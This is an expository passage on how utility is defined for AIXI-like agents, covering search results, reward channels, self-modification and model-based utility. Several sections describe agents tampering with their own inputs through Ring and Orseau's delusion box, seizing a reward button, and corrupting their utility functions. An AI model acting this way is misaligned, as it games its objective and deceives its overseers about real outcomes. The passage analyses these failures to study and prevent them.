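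UCT handles the problem by reversing the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes. The same selection rule then favours the replies that are worst for the program, so more of the simulations follow the opponent's winning reply and the move's average falls towards 0. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's random games, the error rate of plain Monte Carlo search stopped falling while it was still significant, whereas UCT converged to the right move.

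The search uses the program's utility twice, once as the program's own goal and once, with the sign reversed, as an assumption about what the opponent wants. That assumption is true by definition in a game where one side's win is the other's loss, but it would be wrong for a trading partner, who may gain from the same outcomes as the agent.

An agent can also treat an opponent as part of the environment, learn to predict its replies, and average over the predictions. It can then exploit a weak opponent's habits, which a search that assumes perfect play would ignore, but only as long as the opponent keeps them.

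### An approximation of AIXI that runs

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, whose journal version appeared in 2011, combines AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search. Like AIXI, its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a mixture to predict and a search to plan, but its versions of both can run on a workstation.

The model turns each percept into a string of bits and predicts the bits one at a time. Its basic component is a prediction suffix tree, which uses the most recent bits to look up the probability of the next one. In one small tree, the probability of a 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 if both were 0. The agent learns these probabilities from counts. After a zeros and b ones in the same context, the probability of a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7.

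Since the agent does not know which tree fits its environment, it mixes the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth and weights each tree by 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. With a maximum depth of 3, the small tree above takes five bits to describe and gets a weight of 1/32. This weighting resembles AIXI's prior, with suffix trees in place of programs.

The number of trees grows so fast with depth that no computer could list them. Context tree weighting, the CTW in the agent's name, still calculates the exact mixture, with work per bit proportional only to the depth. For each context, it calculates the probability of the bits seen there twice, once without looking further back and once after splitting the context by the next earlier bit, then averages the two with equal weight. Repeating this from the longest contexts to the shortest covers every tree in the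 mixture.

Some of the bits in each percept encode the reward. In the Pacman test described below, a percept has 16 bits of observation and 8 of reward, and the model predicts all 24 by the same method. The utility is the sum of the rewards these bits encode, so utility in MC-AIXI-CTW is predicted reward, as in AIXI.

The planner, ρUCT, is a version of UCT that works with any such model ρ. It stores averages for histories instead of states. It updates the model during each simulation as if the simulated percepts were real, and reverses the updates when the simulation ends. The estimated value of a plan that starts with an experiment, such as pulling the right lever first in the lever box, therefore includes what the agent would gain by using the result.

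In the Tiger problem, a standard test, a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door to the gold, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening, which indicates the right door 85 per cent of the time. After one listen, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees with the first, the probability of being right rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7. A planner can work out the value of listening again only if its simulated futures include changes of belief.

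The agent learned a model of each test problem from scratch, partly by taking random actions. The table shows how much experience and search effort it used to come close to the best possible performance. It also compares ρUCT with a simpler planner that averages random rollouts for each first action without building a tree.

| Problem | Rewards | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward with ρUCT | Average reward without a tree |
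|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 1 at the goal | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 10 for cheese, −10 for a wall, −1 for a move | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 10 for gold, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | as Tiger, but 30 for gold | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 1 at one corner | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
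| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | chips won or lost | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The searches took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per action on the hardware of the time. The agent matched or beat two competing learning agents on every problem in the table. But the last two columns are close for every problem except Extended Tiger, where the agent must listen while sitting and stand up before it can open a door. On most of these problems, learning a good model mattered more than planning several steps ahead, so the results are better evidence for context tree weighting than for ρUCT.

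The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent could not see the whole maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* lists as a shortcoming. Yet the stated rewards are 10 for each food pellet, 100 for clearing the maze, and penalties for moving, hitting walls and getting caught, with nothing for catching a ghost. Chasing ghosts might still help indirectly, but the agent's utility differed somewhat from a human player's idea of good Pacman.

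AIXI may explore because it plans for its whole life. The agent that approximates it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which rarely left time to benefit from an experiment, so it needed random actions while it learned. The claim that it converges on the expectimax value also relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem, so the gap in that theorem's proof affects this claim too.

The model was another limit, since suffix trees could not realistically have learned to predict camera images or sound. Later systems got further by using neural networks. MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, also runs a tree search inside a learned model, with learned estimates at the leaves. It achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari video games. Work closer to AIXI continued on a small scale, including Catt and colleagues' experiments comparing self-predicting and planning agents.

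### What a search with a finite budget maximises

A convergence theorem describes a search that can run forever. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues (2020) worked out what a search approximately maximises after a finite number of simulations. Their main example is AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network and plays Go, chess and shogi.

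Before AlphaZero searches, its network assigns each action a probability. These probabilities form its prior policy, which is a prior over actions, whereas AIXI's is over environments. The selection rule multiplies the exploration bonus by the action's prior probability, so the search first explores moves to which the network gave high probabilities. AlphaZero then chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each action, not directly by the highest average value.

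Grill and colleagues show that the shares of visits track the probabilities y that maximise

Σₐ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(prior, y)

where q(a) is the average return that the search has found for action a. The first term is the expected return from choosing actions with probabilities y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior policy, because KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight λ is c√N/(K + N), for N simulations, K actions and a constant c, so it shrinks roughly like 1/√N.

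Take two actions with average returns of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and let c = 1. If these averages stay fixed, the best share for A is as follows:

| Simulations | Prior policy: A 50%, B 50% | Prior policy: A 10%, B 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 97% |

Maximising the return alone would give A 100 per cent in every cell. With 10 simulations and a prior policy that favours B, the formula gives B 85 per cent, even though B has the lower average. In a real search the averages change as it runs, so the formula describes only where the visits are heading at a given moment.

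Grill and colleagues derive a similar result for UCT, which has no prior policy and is biased towards trying all actions equally often. This bias matters less than the one in AlphaZero, where the visit counts determine which action the program takes. A UCT program that takes the action with the highest average value uses the visits only to make its averages more accurate.

To test the theory, they changed a scaled-down MuZero to calculate the best action probabilities exactly instead of approximating them with visit counts. On Atari *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the changed program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations on, the two performed similarly. The experiment supports the idea that visit counts are a rough approximation to a better-defined objective, and that the approximation error matters mainly when there are few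 simulations.

It seems better to define AlphaZero's utility as the score of the game, without the penalty. The prior policy and the number of simulations limit how well a short search can maximise that score. The program's moves do approximately maximise the whole expression, which is a reason to count the penalty as part of the utility. But λ depends on the number of simulations, so the same program would then have a different utility function on a faster computer.

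## The view that utility is a function of the whole predicted history

A robot can seize its teacher's button because its score arrives through an external channel that it can interfere with. One remedy is to delete the reward channel. The agent then receives only observations, and it uses a function its designer wrote in advance to score the histories it predicts. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such agents observation-utility maximisers. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same change to AIXI.

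### AIXI without rewards

The new equation differs from Hutter's in one place, apart from the missing rewards in the percepts:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) { u(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

Here q runs over the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁…oₘ, u is the utility function, and U is still the universal machine. The prior and the expectimax search are unchanged. Since u depends on the whole history, including past steps, the agent's earlier actions can change which future is best.

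The designer expresses the earlier goal of pulling two different levers in either order by setting u to 1 for histories with two different pulls and to 0 for the rest. After pulling left, the agent pulls right regardless of the reward the box gives. AIXI would pull right only if it expected the box to reward it for doing so.

Bowling and colleagues showed that for any such utility, some history-based reward can represent it, so the new agent's advantage is easy to overstate. But that reward has to come from the environment, and AIXI's mixture contains programs that generate rewards by different rules. Under the new equation, the same actions and observations always get the same score, whichever program produced the observations. A sum of received rewards also can't distinguish two histories with equal rewards. The function u can, for instance by counting each room a robot photographs only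 once, or by penalising an action that leaves no trace in the observations. It can also depend on the agent's own probabilities, which the environment can't access.

Dewey points out that any agent can be described as maximising a utility function of its history. The function gives a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it would have acted anyway, and 0 to all others. So the claim that an agent maximises some function of its history rules out no behaviour unless the function is specified.

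The drawback is that somebody has to write the function beforehand, and for a tidying robot that means a rule that maps years of camera images to tidiness. Heinisch admits that this is strictly harder than supplying rewards. She also calls it strictly safer, partly because one can always recover the reward system by letting u add up rewards. That reason seems insufficient, because it shows only that agents with this kind of utility function include reward-based agents. A careless function of camera images may be as easy to exploit as a reward button.

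### Four agents from one template

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses a slightly different template. A function u scores the history at every step, and a horizon function sets how much each future step counts. The agent plans by expectimax with a prior ρ. The paper compares four agents, which also appear in a companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011).

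| Agent | Utility of the history h at one step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | All steps up to a fixed distance, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations achieve the goal at that step (possible only once), otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed distance, equally |
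| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the universal mixture as its prior.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history, so the agent tries to rule out as much of that weight as possible. In the lever box with programs A and B, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, pulling left excludes neither program, so the utility is −1. Pulling right leaves a weight of 0.8 with probability 0.8 and a weight of 0.2 with probability 0.2, for an average utility of −0.68, so the agent pulls right. It would pull right however long program B was, whereas AIXI stopped pulling right once B was a few bits longer.

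### Endless histories and the need for continuity

With a fixed lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many histories, so some plan is always best. Wyeth and Hutter drop the fixed lifetime and apply u to infinite histories, in which case there may be no best plan.

In their example, an agent chooses at every step whether to wait or act. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and it never receives anything else. There is no discounting. Acting later always yields more, with 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, gives an earlier version of the example and explains that an agent that always takes the action with the best prospects will wait at every step and receive nothing.

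Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous. This means that the utilities of the best and worst continuations after the first n steps of a history both approach the utility of the history itself as n grows. In the example, u is not continuous, because waiting forever has a utility of 0, yet after any number of waits some continuations are still worth almost 1. If u is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy exists.

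Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy the condition because the distant future can add almost nothing to them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the example acts at step 4, where the discounted payoff peaks. Continuity is sufficient for a best policy to exist but not necessary, and it excludes some harmless goals. For example, a utility that is 1 for any endless run in which the lever box eventually pays something is not continuous, although trying all the levers is clearly a good policy for it.

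Mennen offers a fallback for designers who don't want to accept continuity. On the first step, the agent picks a tiny ε, chooses any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the limit, and follows it forever. For ε = 0.01, "act at step 101" would be close enough. The agent has to commit to the policy because if it reconsidered at step 101, it would find a reason to wait longer.

Unbounded utilities cause a different failure. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that this probability has a computable lower bound. He proves that if u is a computable function of the percepts and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If u has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

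The average does not converge because short programs can produce enormous outcomes. A program of 200 bits has a weight of about 10^(−60). If 200 bits are enough to describe percepts worth 10^1000 to the agent, that program alone contributes 10^940 to the average. As programs get longer, their weights shrink at a computable rate, but the largest number that a program of a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. De Blanc's environments also agree with everything the agent has observed, so no amount of evidence rules them all out. They deliver their percepts whatever the agent does, so every policy gets the same score and the agent can't use the scores to choose between policies.

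De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem: a utility that depends on something other than percepts, an uncomputable utility, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility, which he considers perhaps the simplest. Wyeth and Hutter's condition already guarantees that utility is bounded, because a continuous function on infinite histories built from finitely many symbols is always bounded.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

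Some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of them, so the universal mixture has to include them. If such programs hold a tenth of the weight, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to only 0.9. The missing probability is the semimeasure loss. For a mixture ν and a history h,

L(h) = ν(h) − Σₛ ν(hs)

where s runs over every symbol that could come next. Hutter's agent never had to interpret this quantity, because missing probability contributes no reward. An agent that scores whole histories has to give some utility to a history that breaks off.

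Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations. On the older one, the loss is the probability that the agent dies, and the designer assigns utilities to finite histories. They argue that it is just as natural to interpret the loss as ignorance. The history does continue, but the model gives no information about how. The agent then has a whole set of candidate distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability, and it can score a policy by the worst of them. The tool for this is the Choquet integral, which for a utility that is never negative is

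∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

For each threshold b, missing probability counts only if every possible continuation reaches b. A history that breaks off therefore gets the utility of its worst continuation.

They illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For an agent that always takes action 2, the table shows when the interaction may end and what the history is then worth. In the last column, each lost step counts as a reward of 1, the lowest this environment allows.

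| Rewards received before the end | Probability | Utility if the end is death | Utility with the worst continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Average over all cases | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that interprets the loss as death takes the safe action, since 1 is more than 2/3. An agent that expects the worst continuation takes the risky action, since 4/3 is more than 1, even though its rule is supposed to be pessimistic. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the second value is higher than the first. The 4/3 comes from adding the lost steps, 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/8 · 1/4 + …, which contribute another 2/3. A third rule, from Ray Solomonoff, ignores the programs that have stopped and rescales the rest, so action 2 never fails and is worth 2.

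Both interpretations depend awkwardly on how the rewards are specified. Under the worst-case rule, the result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list also included 0, the worst continuation would have reward 0, and the value of the risky action would drop to 2/3 even if no environment ever gave that reward. Under the death interpretation, the result depends on where zero lies on the scale. If we subtract 2 from every reward, action 1 gives −1 and action 2 gives 0. The risky action is then worth 0 and the safe one −1, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. Earlier work had already found suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Adding a constant to all rewards was harmless for an agent with a fixed lifetime, and it remains harmless under the worst-case rule, because subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the values of both actions by 2.

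Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death. They also show that if a program can approximate the utility and the probabilities from below, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below too. This isn't true in general of the value under the death interpretation. However, they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The mathematics doesn't determine the utility of a history that breaks off, so a designer probably has to treat it as part of the goal.

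### Changing the function itself

Even without a reward channel, the agent has to compute the score somewhere. In a 2011 Usenet discussion of *Learning What to Value*, Curt Welch objected that any real agent of Dewey's kind would contain hardware that calculates the expected value, and that a clever enough agent could alter that hardware.

Heinisch studies the problem by imagining a screen that displays the agent's utility function and may later display a different one. A commenter on her post describes a small game. The agent moves twice, choosing A or B each time, and its utilities are 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the moves, a program that the agent knows about will swap the values of AA and AB.

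- An agent that ignores the coming change plays A and expects to play A again. After the swap it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, worth −1 by its original function.
- An agent that foresees the change, but judges the outcome by its original function, plays B. It will play B again after the swap, and BB is worth 1.
- An agent that judges by whichever function it will have at the end plays A and then B, and collects 10 on the new scale.

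The last kind of agent is easy to corrupt. It would accept what Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of maximal utility in exchange for becoming a program that takes the same action forever. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function, as the agent that plays B twice does.

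This is a good answer to Welch as far as the design goes. Such an agent gains nothing by raising a number in its own memory, because its current utility function scores histories, which don't include that number. But histories do include observations, which the agent may be able to change.

### The delusion box

De Blanc calls defining utility on percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. Ring and Orseau turn that worry into a thought experiment.

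They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box", through which every observation passes on its way to the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box, which can replace the observation with anything the agent chooses. At the start, the box passes observations on unchanged. The box stands for any real shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as a picture of a tidy room taped over a camera.

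The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than P · 1, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, which generously assumes full reward in a world without boxes. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

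P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. The agent may be less restrained than these figures suggest, because if a failed attempt left its rewards unchanged, any positive probability of success would be enough.

Removing the reward channel does not stop the goal-seeking agent from using the box. Suppose the shortest string of observations that satisfies its goal has length n, and producing such observations without the box takes l actions. Each step of delay halves the utility, so using the box is worth more than P · 2^(−n), and acting without it is worth less than 2^(−l). The agent will therefore use the box if P > 2^(n−l), and may use it at smaller values of P. For a goal that takes ten actions in the world but only three observations in the box, a probability of 1/128 is enough.

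The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can program a constant signal and then never make a prediction error. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer errors in learning that the box exists than in learning what the inner environment is like, so it finds the box before it has finished learning about that environment.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent chooses not to use the box. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will show and learns nothing from those observations about the world behind it. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to a world without a box and 1/8 to each of four worlds that have a box but different inner environments. Using the box can rule out the first world, which lowers ρ(h) to 1/2. To lower it to 1/8, the agent has to look at what the inner environment sends.

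Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The two inequalities follow from their premises, but Ring and Orseau assume, without showing, that the agent has explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument needs. Their argument for the prediction-seeking agent is a sketch based on the number of prediction errors. Their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and concludes only that this version won't use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

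They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems optimistic, because although the agent avoids the box, it does so only because faked observations are uninformative, and that doesn't help someone who wants it to tidy a room. It may not even learn much of interest. A machine that flips a fair coin roughly halves ρ(h) with every flip, so the agent might settle for watching coin flips.

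A reinforcement-learning agent that deceives itself needs to fake only its reward, so it can still see everything else. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them to the world. This matters when the environment can also alter the agent's code. In a simple case of that kind, Ring and Orseau argue, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because its reward is permanently at its maximum and it has nothing else to protect. A goal-seeking agent has to find somewhere safe first or pursue its goal without faking anything, because it can't watch for danger while its observations are faked.

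A defender of history-based utility can reply that the history includes actions, so in the thought experiment u could give 0 to every history in which the agent reprograms the box. This would work there because the part of the action that controls the box is labelled, but a real designer would have to recognise in advance every sequence of motor commands that ends with a picture in front of the camera. Mennen makes this objection to Heinisch's proposal. A function of actions and observations can punish behaviour that looks like tampering, but the list of such behaviour would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. Mennen suggests applying the utility function to the program that generates the observations. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, similarly wants to define utility on the agent's model of the environment.

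## The view that utility is a function of the modelled world

A utility function of camera images can't distinguish a tidy room from a good picture of one, but the person who wanted the room tidied would care about the difference. People care about many things that they aren't observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged it from a mental model inferred from earlier observations. His model also overrides his observations when he watches a film on television. He knows that films are make-believe, so watching one doesn't change what he believes about the dogs.

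The agent will never observe some of these things. *The Pointers Problem*, a post about what human values refer to, gives the example of someone who went missing ten years ago. One can want this person to be living a happy life even if one never finds out whether they are. To act on such a preference, an agent only needs to know how its utility changes with the things its actions affect, and doesn't need a complete picture of the world.

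On this view, utility is a function of the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. Observations matter because they are evidence about that state.

### Utility inside the sum over programs

AIXI's equation multiplies the sum of rewards by the total weight of the programs that print a given list of percepts. The result is the same if one multiplies each program's weight by the rewards first and then adds up. But once the rewards are inside the sum over programs, a designer can replace them with a function that takes the program itself as an argument. Mennen does this in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*:

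aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) { Σ(q) u(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

As before, q runs over the programs for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁…oₘ. The observations need not be an input to u, because q and the actions determine them, along with everything else that happens in the modelled world. Computing u can involve running q and inspecting any part of q's memory, including parts that never influence a percept.

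Suppose a robot can either tidy a room or tape a picture of a tidy room over its camera. In program A, which has a weight of 0.8, the robot's arm works. In program B, which has a weight of 0.2, the arm jams when the robot tries to tidy, but the robot can still tape up the picture.

| | Tidy the room | Tape up the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Program A (0.8) | Image tidy, room tidy | Image tidy, room messy |
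| Program B (0.2) | Image messy, room messy | Image tidy, room messy |
| Average utility if only the image counts | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average utility if only the room counts | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that scores images tapes up the picture, and an agent that scores the room inside each program tidies.

Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of faking its own inputs, since u only has to compute everything that happens in a program and rate how desirable it is. This is difficult because a program is a string of bits with no label on the part that represents the room, and infinitely many programs represent the same room in different ways. The function has to find the room in all of them and distinguish it from a picture in front of the camera. If it confuses the two in program A, the robot will use the tape again.

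### What a function of the history can already express

Mennen's change does not affect which behaviours a utility function can produce, because for every utility function on programs there is a utility function on histories that leads to exactly the same actions, and vice versa.

Going from histories to programs is easy: give each program the utility of the history it produces. For the other direction, take a history h and average the utilities of all the programs that produce it, weighted as AIXI weights them:

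u(h) = Σ(q) u(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q)) / Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Both sums run over the programs that print the observations in h when given the actions in h. Heinisch's equation multiplies u(h) by the total weight of those programs. That weight is also the denominator here, so the two cancel, leaving the bracket in Mennen's equation. Each plan therefore gets the same score from both agents.

In the robot example, the converted function gives 1 to the history "tidy, tidy image" and 0 to "tape, tidy image", which it can do because a history includes the agent's actions. A defender of history-based utility would have wanted to write this function from the start, but writing it directly requires the designer to work out in advance, for every sequence of actions and images, whether it is evidence of a tidy room. If utility is defined on programs instead, the designer states what counts as a tidy room, and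 the agent learns which histories are evidence of one.

The conversion also makes the function harder to compute. Its denominator is AIXI's probability for the history, which no algorithm can calculate exactly. An algorithm can approximate it from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints h. If the programs' utilities are never negative and can also be approximated from below, then so can the numerator. But the quotient of two rising estimates may rise or fall, so one never knows whether the current figure is too high or too low. Wyeth and Hutter's result about approximating the worst-case value requires a utility that an algorithm can approximate from below, so it doesn't automatically cover the converted function. Converting in the other direction causes no comparable problem, which is a modest technical reason to define utility on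 programs.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard also wants utility to depend on the inside of the model, but his agent uses one model at a time. He works with models that involve chance, such as Markov decision processes, so that a single model can describe a random world. The first step is to pick the most probable model given the history:

λ(h) = arg max(q) P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that model q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h, and ρ(q) is 2 to the power of minus the length of q in bits. For instance, a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin model gives them a probability of 0.125, so if it is even one bit shorter, it is selected until further observations favour the other model.

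The second step is to average a utility over what might be going on inside the chosen model. Write q₀ for λ(h) and z for a possible history of the model's hidden states. Then

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

This averages over hidden states but not over models. An agent takes into account its uncertainty about whether the room is tidy, but acts as if its model were correct even if it is unsure of that. The planner that pulled left in the lever box did the same.

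With the shortcut, a computer can calculate the utility. No known algorithm finds λ(h) itself, but practical methods find good models, and for a model with finitely many states the sum over hidden states is finite.

Since the agent starts without a model, Hibbard gives it a separate training utility that rewards learning. At some step M, when its predictions are accurate enough, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. The designer has to write that function before anyone knows what the model will look like, so the function contains a description, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches that description.

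### Three hidden variables and a display the agent can overwrite

Hibbard's first example is small enough to work through. The environment has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At each step:

- s becomes "r xor v" (true if exactly one of the old r and v was true) with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01
- r takes the old value of s
- v takes the old value of r

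Apart from the 1 per cent flips, the variables either cycle through seven states or all stay false. The agent has two displays, which normally show s and v, but it never sees r.

Its action also has four parts, a, b, c and d. If b is true, the displays show c and d, which the agent chose, instead of s and v. This gives the agent a simple delusion box. The utility function is 1 when a equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise, so the agent's task is to keep naming the value of a variable it can't see.

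During training, the agent can discover a third variable. If it overwrites the displays for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes at the position it would have reached without the interruption. That position must be stored somewhere other than the displays, and two true-or-false variables can't represent seven different states. To check that the real rules are the shortest explanation, Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values. Only the real rules, and the same rules with the two inputs of xor swapped, reproduced the cycle. The agent might still learn a model in which a influences s if the random flips happened to coincide with steps on which a was true, but Hibbard considers such coincidences very improbable after long training.

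Suppose the agent has learned the right model. The description then fits r, and the second step of the construction gives

- u(h) = P(r is true | h) if a is true
- u(h) = P(r is false | h) if a is false

If both probabilities are 0.5, the utility is 0.5 whatever the agent does. The agent can do better only by making one of them as close to 1 as possible, which means estimating r as accurately as it can. The values on the displays don't appear in the utility, so the agent can't raise its score by changing them. The only relevant effect of overwriting them is to hide s and v. The model predicts that this will make later estimates of r less accurate, so the agent leaves b false.

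One can also calculate how much the agent would lose if it stopped looking at the displays. The hidden r always equals the value s had one step earlier, so an agent that watches the displays knows r and scores 1 every time. An agent that stops looking can still predict r from the last state it saw, but every possible flip makes the prediction less certain.

| Steps since the agent last looked | Probability of naming r correctly |
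|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

Even a single overwritten step costs 0.01 on the next one.

In Hibbard's second example, utility depends on a variable, s, that the agent observes on a display it can overwrite. The variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the current s. It can be sure of matching s on three steps in four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it always overwrites the display, it has to guess on every step and averages 0.5. Utility depends on s rather than on the display because the agent's model represents the two separately. When the agent stops overwriting, the old value reappears, so something other than the display must have stored it. If the designer had defined utility on the display itself, the agent could have set the display to match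 its last action and scored 1 at every step.

Hibbard proves that the agent won't instead change its utility function so that overwriting increases utility, provided that the agent's discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

### When looking is no longer worth anything

These are only two examples, and Hibbard acknowledges that he has no proof for a broad class of agents. In both, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variables, so the agent only has to guess their values.

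The argument also depends on the flips. If we replace 0.99 with 1 in the first example, every entry in the right-hand column becomes 1. An agent that has learned the rules and seen the state once can then calculate r forever without observing again. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model places no higher value on continuing to observe than on stopping. Such an agent has no reason either to overwrite its displays or to leave them alone, so even a slight convenience could lead it to overwrite them.

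This does no harm if the model is right, because the agent still acts on the true state of the world. It is dangerous if the model is wrong, because the agent can discover the error only by observing, and an agent that plans with λ(h) alone treats its model as certain. Mennen's agent is less vulnerable because its mixture keeps some weight on every program that fits the history. As long as some of those programs disagree about what will happen next, an observation may be useful. Hibbard's own remedy is to keep bringing back the training utility after step M, for example in alternating periods, so that the agent keeps learning for reasons unrelated to its goal.

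### Worlds that look the same from outside

A utility function defined on the model's internal state can distinguish between programs that no observation could tell apart. In a version of the lever box with a mouse inside and no display, the utility is 1 for each step on which the mouse gets food. The left lever feeds the mouse in program A, which is 10 bits long, and the right lever does in program B, which is 12 bits long. Both programs print the same blank percepts for every sequence of actions.

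AIXI's weights for the two programs start at 0.8 and 0.2 and stay there, because no percept contradicts either program. Mennen's agent therefore pulls left at every step, for an expected utility of 0.8. If the programming language had made B the shorter program by two bits, the agent would have pulled right at every step instead. Extra exploration can help AIXI overcome a dogmatic prior, but here there is no evidence to collect, so only the prior can determine the programs' weights. Hibbard's agent uses the prior more crudely, selecting A and ignoring B.

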